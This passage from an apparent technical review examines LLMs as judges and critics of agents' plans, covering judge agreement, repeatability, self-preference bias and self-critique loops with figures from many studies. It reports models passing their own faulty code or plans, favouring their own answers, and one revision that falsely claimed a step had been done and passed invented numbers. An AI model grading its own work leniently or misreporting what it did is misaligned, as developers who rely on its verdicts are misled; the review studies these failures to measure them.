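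Nathan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 each score plans by 14 planners for 50 new questions, then compared how the two judges ranked the planners. The rank correlation was 0.84 for dependencies and 0.72 for the fit of tools to steps. It was only 0.35 for complete use of tools, although both judges had agreed with people 94.1% of the time on this criterion for a different set of plans. The researchers point out that few plans contain a step that needs both tools, so that ranking depends on a small number of cases.

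Amazon's Nova Lite wrote the first drafts for the 80 tuning questions and people guided the revisions, so none of these figures measures how well a judge scores its own plans. A bias towards its own output could add further errors.

### Specialised judges for agents' runs

Jia and colleagues found a similar advantage for specialised judges, which caught 95% of the marked errors, compared with about 54% for a single general judge. The difference was largest for minor errors, where the specialised judges caught 80.7% and the single judge caught less than 30%.

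The researchers tested whether the single judge had lacked background by giving it a description of the agent system. This barely changed the number of errors it noticed, but it pointed to the right place for 49% of the errors instead of 31%. The specialised judges had other advantages besides a narrow task, however. Their prompts included one or two marked examples, and an error counted as caught if any of the judges responsible for it noticed it, which gave them more chances to catch it than a single judge had.

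The result for plan quality, the dimension closest to this report's subject, is much less certain because only 14 of the 281 errors in the test set concerned it. The judge caught ten of those 14, a recall of 71%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. The judge's precision was 37%, or ten correct reports out of 27.

Jia and colleagues suggest that the measured precision is too low because people had not marked every real error, so some correct reports counted as false alarms. There may also be another reason. The judge's accuracy of 92.5% works out exactly if the calculation covers only the 281 marked errors: ten correctly assigned to plan quality, four missed, 17 wrongly assigned to it and 250 correctly left to other judges. In that case, the 17 "false alarms" were real errors of another kind, and the calculation would not measure how often the judge objects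 to a sound plan, which a developer needs to know to estimate false rejects.

The prompt's wording had a large effect on this judge. With only a general definition of plan quality, it caught 33% of the errors. Adding a handwritten description of the agent and marked examples raised this to 52%, and a prompt written by an automatic optimiser raised it to 76%. A stricter model judge counted the caught errors, which is why the handwritten prompt scored lower than in the human check. Out of 14 errors, the judge caught about six more with the optimised prompt than with the general one.

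Plan quality was also the least repeatable dimension. Over five runs on the same records, its Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63, compared with 0.73 for logical consistency, 0.91 for tool selection and 0.93 for efficiency. An automatic search for a more stable prompt raised plan quality's alpha to 0.81, mainly by adding more detailed scoring rules. But the search selected only for low variation between runs, so a prompt that led the judge to make the same mistake every time would have done equally well.

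### Repeatable and correct

A judge can be repeatable, giving the same verdict each time it sees the same plan, without being correct. In the supplier example, a judge that assumes the delivery records include arrival dates may wrongly answer "yes" in all of a hundred runs.

Sunkavalli measured repeatability and accuracy separately. Nine of the 12 essay judges met the study's standard for repeatability with a single scoring, and the other three needed two. The standard for accuracy was the typical difference between two trained people who had scored the same English essays. The best model came closer than that to the human score on only one of four sets. Averaging several runs of one judge reduces random variation but not any consistent error.

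One such error is severity. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human reference on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. Yet the correlation with human scores was nearly the same for all 12 judges, between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer who chose a judge by correlation would not see this difference, and far more work would pass a fixed threshold with Llama as the judge than with Claude.

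Severity can also change when a developer switches to a newer version of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same essays 133 points less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If the model were used as a gate for plans, a change like that would look like a sudden decline in their quality.

Human scores can correct part of a judge's error. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to estimate each judge's average offset and subtracted it, which reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with people about particular essays. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions of a judge was enough to detect a change of version in four of five cases, but the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays. A developer could keep a similar set of plans with human verdicts and test every new judge on it before using that judge to gate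 plans.

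## Leniency towards the model's own work

When the planner and the judge are the same model, its scores can be too generous for three reasons:

- **General leniency:** the judge passes too many faults in any plan, whoever wrote it.
- **Self-preference bias:** the judge passes faults in its own plans that it would catch in another model's.
- **Shared blind spots:** the judge lacks the same knowledge that the planner lacked, so it misses the fault in anyone's plan.

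The model is likely to overlook the missing arrival dates in the supplier plan, because it would probably make the same assumption when grading the plan as when writing it.

An experiment can separate the three causes by changing who wrote the faulty plan and which fault it contains. Suppose a judge passes 30% of the faults in its own plans. If only one cause were at work, its pass rates might look like this (the figures are invented):

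| Cause | Own plan | Another model's plan, same fault | Another model's plan, different fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| General leniency | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Self-preference bias | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Shared blind spot | 30% | 30% | 10% |

An experiment without the middle column can detect general leniency but can't distinguish self-preference from a blind spot. The difference matters because replacing the judge with an unrelated model should remove self-preference, but it removes a blind spot only if the new judge has the missing knowledge.

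### How often judges pass their own failures

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models produce answers and then judge their own and one another's, one yes-or-no criterion at a time. In two of their three tests, a program could check whether each criterion was met. One of these used 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The other used 177 programming problems, and the judge had to decide whether code passed each of the problem's unit tests.

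Their measure starts from the criteria that a model's output really fails. Let O(J, G) be the share of model G's failed criteria that judge J marks as met. The self-preference ratio of judge J is then:

R(J) = O(J, J) / (average of O(J, G) over all unrelated models G)

The average leaves out other models from the judge's own family. A ratio of 1 means the judge is no more lenient towards its own work than towards unrelated models' work. Dividing by the rate for other models removes general leniency from the result, but not blind spots.

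GPT-5's code failed 337 unit tests. As a judge, GPT-5 marked 128 of those (38.0%) as passed. It also marked as passed an average of 1.88% of the failures from the ten unrelated models. The ratio of the two rates is 0.380 / 0.0188, or about 20.

In self-evaluation, the gate has to catch the model's own failures, and GPT-5 would have let through 38% of its failures on the coding tests. Even so, 97% of its verdicts on these tests were right. Its own failures accounted for only about 0.5% of the roughly 70,000 verdicts it gave on the 12 models' code, so the 128 it wrongly passed lowered its overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

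The next table gives the results for all 12 judges. The first three columns of figures come from the coding tests, and the last two give the ratios for instruction following and for medical answers.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Coding ratio | Instruction ratio (95% interval) | Medical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 1.54 |
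| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 1.06 (0.92–1.20) | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 1.15 (0.88–1.44) | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 0.71 |
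| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 1.05 (0.91–1.20) | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 30.4% | 28.1% | 1.08 | 1.05 (0.93–1.15) | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 1.12 |

GPT-5 is an outlier. Apart from the two OpenAI models, the coding ratios run from 0.83 to 2.21. The ratio is also a poor guide to which model would best screen its own code. Llama 4 Scout has a ratio of only 1.17, but it passed 79% of its own failures, twice GPT-5's share, because it was lenient towards all the models. Qwen 3 235B passed 6.3% of its own failures, but only 65% of its verdicts were right because it rejected much working code.

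The instruction-following results are much less certain. Eleven of the 12 ratios are above 1, but Pombal and colleagues found a statistically significant effect for only two judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B. GPT-5 failed only 32 of the instructions and, as a judge, marked seven of those failures as passes, so its true ratio, estimated at 1.47, could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.5.

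No program can decide whether a medical answer meets the criteria, so the researchers used a majority vote of five large models as the reference. They measured the difference between each judge's score for a model and the reference score, then subtracted the judge's average difference to remove its general leniency. On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points too many and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 too many. Biases of this size could change the order of closely matched models. The two Llama judges were, if anything, harder on their own answers. The majority vote can be wrong, and it may understate the bias because every judge's family had a vote. When the researchers excluded the judge's own family from the vote, GPT-5's medical ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

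### Are a strong model's mistakes just harder to see?

GPT-5's code passed 94% of the unit tests, the highest share of the 12 models. A good programmer's remaining bugs tend to be subtle, so any judge may miss GPT-5's failures more easily than a weak model's. Pombal and colleagues confirmed that stronger models' failures were concentrated in code that the judges as a group found hard to assess.

They then compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only the tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still more likely to pass its own failures, by a factor of 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. These factors are mostly well below 20, so the difficulty of its mistakes seems to explain only part of the original ratio. Each comparison uses fewer than 250 tests, and the intervals are wide.

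Even with this control, GPT-5 may detect the other model's bug but miss the kind it makes itself, because two programs can fail the same test due to different bugs.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this problem and applied it to earlier findings of self-preference. In those experiments, a judge chose between its own answer and another model's. The researchers selected questions where the judge's answer was worse and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it. Then they replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model and repeated the measurement. If the judge is just as likely to vote for the replacement, the error comes from its difficulty with the question rather than from who wrote the answer.

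About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance under this test. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answer with a probability of 35.3%, but only 6.5 percentage points remained after subtracting its votes for other models' wrong answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, nothing remained. A few models kept a substantial bias, including Gemma 2 9B, whose rate on general requests fell from 43.5% to 22.9 percentage points after the subtraction.

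Most of the models in that study are small or old by current standards, and choosing between two answers differs from marking a criterion. But the result suggests that judges are often lenient towards their own failures because they couldn't answer the question themselves. For the supplier plan, the equivalent test would be to show the judge another model's plan that also calculates late rates from records without arrival dates.

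### When the preference is deserved

A model that writes better plans than its rivals should prefer its own. Roytburg and colleagues therefore separate a judge's votes for itself when its answer is better, which are legitimate, from those when its answer is worse. If *a* is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better, *m* is the chance that it votes for itself on those, and *u* is the chance that it votes for itself on the rest, then:

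bias = (1 − *a*)*u* − *a*(1 − *m*)

The first term measures undeserved credit, and the second measures deserved credit that the judge withheld. Suppose a judge's answer is better on 80% of questions, and it votes for itself on 90% of those questions and 40% of the rest. Both terms are 0.08, so they cancel and the total bias is zero. The judge votes for itself on 80% of all questions, which is the share it deserves, but it still picks its own answer in 40% of the cases where that answer is worse. A gate is exposed to those cases, so the total bias is the wrong figure to check.

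*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) controlled for answer quality differently, by comparing how judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. The researchers subtracted the rank a model gave its own answer from the average rank the other seven gave it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

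All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and only 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but most of that preference was deserved, because the other judges also placed its answers at about 2.0 on average. It ranked its answers 0.97 places higher than they did, when the most it could have added was about one place. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked itself above only 30.2% of its competitors, but it still favoured its own answers, which the other judges ranked 0.73 places lower than it did.

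The doctors in Ansari and colleagues' study had not finished reviewing the answers, so a model's judgement of its own answer can only be compared with the other judges' assessments. When they disagree, the model could sometimes be right.

A judge can favour its own work in a ranking and still score it strictly. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5, because it was even stricter with its rivals' answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a smaller ranking bias but scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did. A gate usually scores one plan at a time rather than ranking several, so Gemini 3.7 Flash would probably make more false accepts on its own work than Terra.

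### A self-evaluation test on plans

These experiments used code, instructions and medical answers. Sun and colleagues ran a small test on plans. People labelled 720 outputs, 60 from each of the 12 models in the Agent Planning Benchmark, as correct or incorrect. The researchers then compared those labels with the verdicts of their judge, Gemini 3 Pro, which was also one of the 12 models.

Gemini 3 Pro accepted 81.7% of its own outputs, and people accepted 78.3% of them, a difference of 3.3 percentage points. For the other 11 models, the difference ranged from −1.7 points for GPT-5 to +8.3 for InternVL3.5-30B and averaged about 3.9. The judge was therefore slightly lenient in general, but no more lenient towards its own outputs. Sun and colleagues conclude that it had no significant self-preference bias.

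The test is weak evidence for that conclusion. With 60 outputs, a difference of 3.3 points is two outputs, so the test could easily have missed a moderate bias. It also compares only totals, in which false accepts and false rejects can cancel out.

The reference plan can give the model knowledge as a judge that it lacked as a planner. The published figures for all 720 outputs imply that Gemini 3 Pro accepted about 14% of the faulty ones with a reference and about 31% without one. Sun and colleagues did not report the self-evaluation test without a reference, but an agent checking its own new plan would not have one.

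### Hiding who wrote the plan

Hiding which model wrote each answer did not reduce self-preference in Ansari and colleagues' study. The judges in the main experiment weren't told whose answers they were reading, but still favoured their own. When the researchers repeated 200 of the questions with every answer labelled with its model's name, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Without the names, the judges may have responded to a familiar style, format or way of reasoning.

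In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a shared list of 200 prewritten sentences, 30 times over. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Because no model had written any of the text, writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection.

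On average, the judges showed effectively no self-preference once the researchers used a statistical model to control for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges. The average was 0.003 points across eight judges, excluding two that gave almost everything similar scores. Before these adjustments, seven of the ten judges appeared to favour their own selections. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

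The bias appeared when the researchers added labels. They paired selections that a judge had previously scored about equally, and described each one either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections described as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and the others about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to the selections described as their own.

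The two studies seem to conflict, because naming the author slightly reduced the bias in one and telling the judge "this is yours" created it in the other. One possible explanation is that a model doesn't always recognize a product name in a list as its own, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. The tasks also differed, since the judge ranked eight medical answers in one study and scored a single selection in the other.

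Self-evaluation often includes such a label unintentionally. If an agent writes a plan and is then told "check your plan" in the same conversation, both the instruction and the history identify the plan as its own. A developer can instead send the plan to the model in a new conversation, with the task and the rubric, and call it "a plan". This takes little effort and also removes the planner's earlier reasoning, which may state as fact that the delivery records contain arrival dates. The evidence that this helps is indirect, because Chae and colleagues varied a phrase, not the conversation history. The model also has the same knowledge in a new conversation, so this change can't be expected to fix a blind spot.

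### Panels, reasoning effort and separate calls

Pombal and colleagues had a panel of five judges from different model families decide each criterion by majority vote. On the coding tests, the ratio for GPT-5's work fell from 20.2 with GPT-5 as the only judge to 4.2 with the panel. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's work, it fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On instruction following, most of the ratios also fell, but no change was statistically significant.

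The remaining 4.2 can't all be self-preference. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so every failure the panel passed needed votes from at least two other judges. Judges from other families evidently accepted some of GPT-5's mistakes too. There were further signs of shared errors in a set of tests that every model's code had failed. The correct verdict was always "no", but the five judges' verdicts agreed more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.154), which means they tended to pass the same failures.

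A panel is therefore weakest against assumptions that its members share. Five models could all assume that delivery records include arrival dates, and all pass the supplier plan. When the researchers compared about 2,500 possible panels, the members' average accuracy predicted low self-preference much better than the number of model families did, so adding a weak judge for variety may do little good.

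More reasoning didn't reduce the bias either. On instruction following, GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 with low reasoning effort, 1.48 with medium and 1.60 with high. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved from its default setting to low effort, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56. The intervals are too wide to show that reasoning makes the bias worse. The ratio can also rise when a model judges its own work more accurately, if its accuracy on other models' work improves even more.

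The format of the question had a clearer effect. Self-preference was much stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they marked an answer against criteria, possibly because their own answer stood out beside the other one. This is a reason for an agent comparing its own plan with another model's to score the two separately.

Judging one criterion per call produced slightly more self-preference than judging all the criteria together. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to explain away a failure. But in Nathan and colleagues' study, judgments from separate prompts matched human judgments far more often than those from a single prompt, so a small increase in bias is probably a poor reason to give up separate prompts. A developer can keep the separate calls and send them to a model other than the one that wrote the plan.

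## Whether a model improves a plan by criticising it

A judge's criticism helps only if it leads to a better plan. Many systems therefore run a loop in which one model writes a plan, criticises it and rewrites it. Researchers usually call the judge in such a loop the critic. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, use this version:

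1. The model writes a plan.
2. In a separate call, the model checks the plan and gives a verdict with reasons.
3. If it judges the plan correct, the loop stops and returns that plan.
4. If not, the system adds the plan and the criticism to the prompt, and the model writes another plan.
5. After a set number of rounds, the loop returns the latest plan, even if the critic rejected it.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, point out that to improve a plan by criticising it, a model must be able to spot a fault, explain it and use the explanation. For the supplier plan, the model must notice the missing dependency, explain that step 4 needs step 3, and add the link without damaging the rest of the plan. The loop ends too early if the critic misses the fault. If the critic rejects a sound plan, the replacement may be worse.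 Even when it rightly rejects a plan, a wrong explanation may lead the planner to rewrite the wrong step.

### Repairs and damage

Revision can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measures the two separately. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *r* is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* is the share of right answers that it spoils, then:

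change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on reading questions, school mathematics and causal inference. The models reconsidered their answers without any new information. Two of the results show how much the starting point matters:

| Model and task | First answers right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
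| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the larger one changed far fewer of its right answers to wrong ones. It still lost accuracy because most of its first answers were already right. At the rates at which it made these two kinds of change, revision lowers accuracy when more than about 87% of the first answers are right. Across all the tests, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

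The wording of the request also mattered. Zhang tried five wordings on the reading questions with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral wording lowered it least, while wordings that pushed harder for a change turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

In a critique loop, *h* cannot exceed the share of right plans that the critic rejects, and *r* cannot exceed the share of wrong plans that it rejects. The loop therefore needs a critic that rarely rejects right plans or accepts wrong ones, and a planner that can write a better plan after a rejection.

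### Early failures

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write, criticise and revise plans for 100 block-stacking problems, with up to 15 rounds per problem. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with its first plan and 55 when it could revise using its own criticism. It solved 88 when the criticism came from VAL, a program that checks formal plans.

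The loop ended with an invalid plan on 45 problems, and GPT-4 had approved 38 (84%) of those plans. That percentage is not its acceptance rate for invalid plans in general, because the loop stops at the first approval. The final plans therefore include every invalid plan that GPT-4 approved but few of those it rejected. In a larger test by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted 64 of 345 invalid block-stacking plans, or 19%. But someone who relies on the loop sees only its final plans, and 41% of the 92 that GPT-4 approved were invalid.

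*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines why earlier studies reported large gains from self-correction. In some of them, the researchers used the known right answers to decide when the model should stop revising. That sets *h* to zero, because the model never reconsiders a right answer. The table shows accuracy with and without this help.

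| Model and test | First answer | One round | Two rounds | Stopping at the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The common-sense test is multiple choice, so a model told that its answer was wrong can improve just by picking another option. Without this feedback, GPT-3.5 changed many right answers to wrong options that also looked relevant.

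Some other gains came from weak first prompts. In one writing task, the feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the initial score was 81.8, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1.

Stechly and colleagues extended the block-stacking test to other problems that a program can check exactly. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. They also disguised the block-stacking problems by replacing the familiar words with unrelated ones. The table shows how many of 100 problems GPT-4 solved. A sound verifier never accepts an invalid answer, and those in this study also accepted every valid answer.

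| Task | First answer | Self-critique | Sound verifier, "wrong" only | Sound verifier, first error explained | Sound verifier, 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Block stacking | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Disguised block stacking | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-critique did worse than the first answer on every task except ordinary block stacking. That gain is the same 40-to-55 result as in the 2023 study, which shares two authors with this one, so it isn't independent confirmation.

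The main problem in graph colouring was that GPT-4 rejected valid colourings. It rejected 113 of 118, and the loop then moved on to worse ones. Its explanations often mentioned links that did not exist. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated correctly that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it as wrong.

In the last column, GPT-4 received the original question each time, without criticism or a record of its failures. On two of the four tasks, this worked about as well as explaining its errors to it, and with 25 attempts it also did better on the Game of 24. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from making many guesses and checking them with a reliable verifier.

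Ordinary block stacking is an exception to that conclusion. GPT-4 solved 87 problems when the verifier explained the first error, but 60 when it reported only that the plan was wrong. Valmeekam and colleagues had found a smaller difference in the same direction, 43 of 50 problems against 37. A correct explanation can therefore help a planner that is fairly close to a solution. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) similarly reports that precise outside feedback occasionally fixed a nearly correct plan but did not reliably produce valid plans.

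### A critic that checks every action

Bohnet and colleagues got much better results from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. On 600 problems with three to five blocks, 49.8% of its first plans and 89.3% of its final plans were right. No outside program judged the plans while the model criticised and revised them.

The critic's prompt defined every action and included instructions to track the state through the whole plan. For each action, the critic had to look up the preconditions, check whether they were met and write out the resulting state.

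In one of their examples, block 5 is on 2, 2 is on 1, 1 is on 4, and 3 is on the table. The goal is to have 3 on 2, 2 on 5, and 1 on 4. One plan reached the goal in six actions but then tried to pick up block 1 from the table. The critic correctly rejected it, because block 1 was on block 4. The plan that the critic approved is valid, but its last two actions lift block 1 off block 4 and put it back, which achieves nothing. The critic had detected the unmet precondition but not that the plan had already reached the goal.

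The next table compares self-critique with a loop in which VAL gave the verdicts. The logistics problems involve delivering packages by truck and plane, and in the grid problems a robot finds its way through rooms with keys.

| Problems | First plan | Self-critique | Self-critique with five votes | VAL as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| 3–5 blocks, disguised | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
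| 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | not tested | 92.7% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | not tested | 95.0% |
| Harder logistics | 18.9% | 32.8% | not tested | 38.8% |
| Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | not tested | 79.8% |
| Harder grid | 39.7% | 43.5% | not tested | 52.3% |

The gap between self-critique and VAL shows how much the critic's mistakes lower the score. With five votes on the smallest block problems, the gap is 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The failures that remain with VAL are the planner's, because it could not write a valid plan in the rounds it had, even with correct verdicts.

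On the harder logistics problems, self-critique raised the success rate by 13.9 points, compared with 19.9 points for VAL's verdicts. Even a perfect critic would have left 61% of those problems unsolved. On the harder grid problems, self-critique added only 3.8 of a possible 12.6 points, so the critic's errors limited improvement more there.

Bohnet and colleagues also tested the critic with parts of its prompt removed, using 1,000 other problems with three to seven blocks. About 56% of the first plans were correct. Each row from the third down shows the result after removing something more from the prompt.

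| Critic | Final accuracy | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt with eight sample critiques, five votes | 84.6% | 14,000 |
| Same prompt, two votes | 84.5% | 12,200 |
| Same prompt, one verdict | 79.7% | 6,300 |
| No sample critiques | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| No definitions of the actions | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| No three-part procedure for each action | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| No instruction to verify each action, only to reason step by step | 57.5% | 3,400 |

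The instructions for checking each action made the most difference. Without them, the loop hardly improved on the first plan. At two calls per round with a single verdict, the loop with the weakest critic lasted an average of 1.7 rounds, compared with about three for the critic in the fourth row. The weakest critic mostly failed by approving faulty plans. Removing the definitions lowered the score by only about five points, perhaps because Gemini had already learned the rules of such a common test problem. A model criticising plans that use a company's unfamiliar tools would not have that advantage.

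Even with the full prompt, the critic most often erred by accepting faulty plans, and it rarely rejected valid ones. Voting added about five points but doubled the number of calls. Five votes did no better than two, where both had to be favourable for a plan to be accepted.

The critic in the 89.3% run had indirect help from an outside verifier, although the method is claimed not to need one. The researchers made sure that the verdicts in the eight sample critiques agreed with a validator's. This probably helped little, since removing the samples lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points in the ablation.

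The method also worked with two other models. Without sample critiques, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the smaller block problems from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%. The much smaller Gemma 2 27B improved modestly on logistics but not on blocks.

### Revising agents' plans

Agents' plans rarely come with a complete list of preconditions. Sun and colleagues tested one round of revision on such plans, using six open models from the Agent Planning Benchmark. Either the model that wrote the plan or Claude Sonnet 4.5 criticised it. Some prompts only asked the critic to find problems, while others listed the benchmark's six error categories, including constraint violations and logic errors.

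The table shows the share of correct answers for InternVL3.5-241B and the average change for all six models. The percentages are consistent with 150 tasks of each kind.

| Method | InternVL, whole plans | InternVL, next steps | Six models, whole plans | Six models, next steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 22.0% | 79.3% | – | – |
| Plain self-critique | 28.7% | 72.7% | +3.4 points | −7.9 points |
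| Self-critique with categories | 51.3% | 72.0% | +21.7 points | −5.0 points |
| Separate critic, plain | 42.7% | 82.0% | +14.8 points | +3.7 points |
| Separate critic with categories | 60.0% | 81.3% | +30.8 points | +4.7 points |

The separate critic doesn't seem to have seen the reference plans, since its printed prompts contain only the task, the tools, any completed steps and the model's first attempt. Its advantage probably came from being a better planner. On the full benchmark, 64.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's whole plans were correct, compared with 18.1% of InternVL's. However, Sun and colleagues had used Claude to expand many of the tasks and write the reference plans. As the critic, Claude may have steered the models towards plans that resembled those references, which the benchmark's judge could see.

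The gain from the error categories is also hard to interpret. The judge marked the revised plans against the same six categories, so the prompt gave the model the judge's criteria. Some of the category descriptions also contained practical advice, such as not to click on screen elements before they appear. As in the writing task that Huang and colleagues re-examined, part of the gain may come from instructions that the first prompt lacked. To find out, researchers would have to include the categories in the first planning prompt as well.

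In one of the next-step failures, a critique made a correct answer worse. The task was to compare early predictions about AI, and the model correctly chose to use a tool to convert phrases such as "5–15 years" into numbers. The critique recommended skipping that step for efficiency. The revised answer wrongly stated that the conversion had already happened and passed invented numbers to the next tool.

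Self-critique may have helped whole plans and harmed next steps only because the model's initial accuracy differed between the two tasks. By Zhang's formula, a model that repaired 43% of wrong answers and spoiled 21% of right ones would produce both of InternVL's results with the categories. Whole plans would gain 29.3 points from an initial 22.0%, and next steps would lose 7.3 points from an initial 79.3%. Sun and colleagues do not report how many answers the model repaired or spoiled, so the true rates may differ between the two tasks.

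In a separate test, criticism also improved plans more than it improved their execution. Gemini 3 Pro criticised GPT-4o's plans after seeing reference information that it was instructed not to reveal. On 200 tasks from τ²-bench, a test of conversational agents, the share of correct plans rose from 35.0% to 65.5%, but the average reward for carrying them out rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. A model criticising its own plan would probably gain less, because the critic in this test had seen the reference information.

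### Why the results differ

The critic's instructions explain part of the disagreement. Bohnet and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Pro on block-stacking problems with the critique prompts that Stechly and colleagues had used. With plans in ordinary English, self-critique raised accuracy only from 18.5% to 19.2%. With step-by-step reasoning and formal notation, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 65.0%. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from how the researchers presented the problem and asked for the check. Even with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy in English reached only 29.7%, and most agents write their plans in ordinary language.

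How easily the model can check an answer also matters. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on tasks other than planning. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which a model can check by substituting the values. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on this task from 75.6% to 93.6% and made none of its right answers wrong. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, self-correction made 38% of the model's right answers wrong, and accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. The multiple-choice test used a separate critique step, so the two results are not perfectly comparable.

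In a word game with no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. A critic that almost always asks for changes is probably not distinguishing good plans from bad ones.

But ease of checking does not explain all the results, because GPT-4 rejected nearly every valid colouring even though a colouring is also simple to check, one link at a time. The newer models may be better at following this procedure, or the prompts may have led them to apply it more carefully. No experiment here varies the model and the prompt separately on the same colouring problems.

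The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that careful self-critique cannot remove a blind spot shared by the planner and the critic. In the blocks game, the prompt gives the complete starting state, so the critic has every fact it needs. But a critic of the supplier plan could follow Bohnet and colleagues' procedure exactly and still assume that the arrival dates exist.

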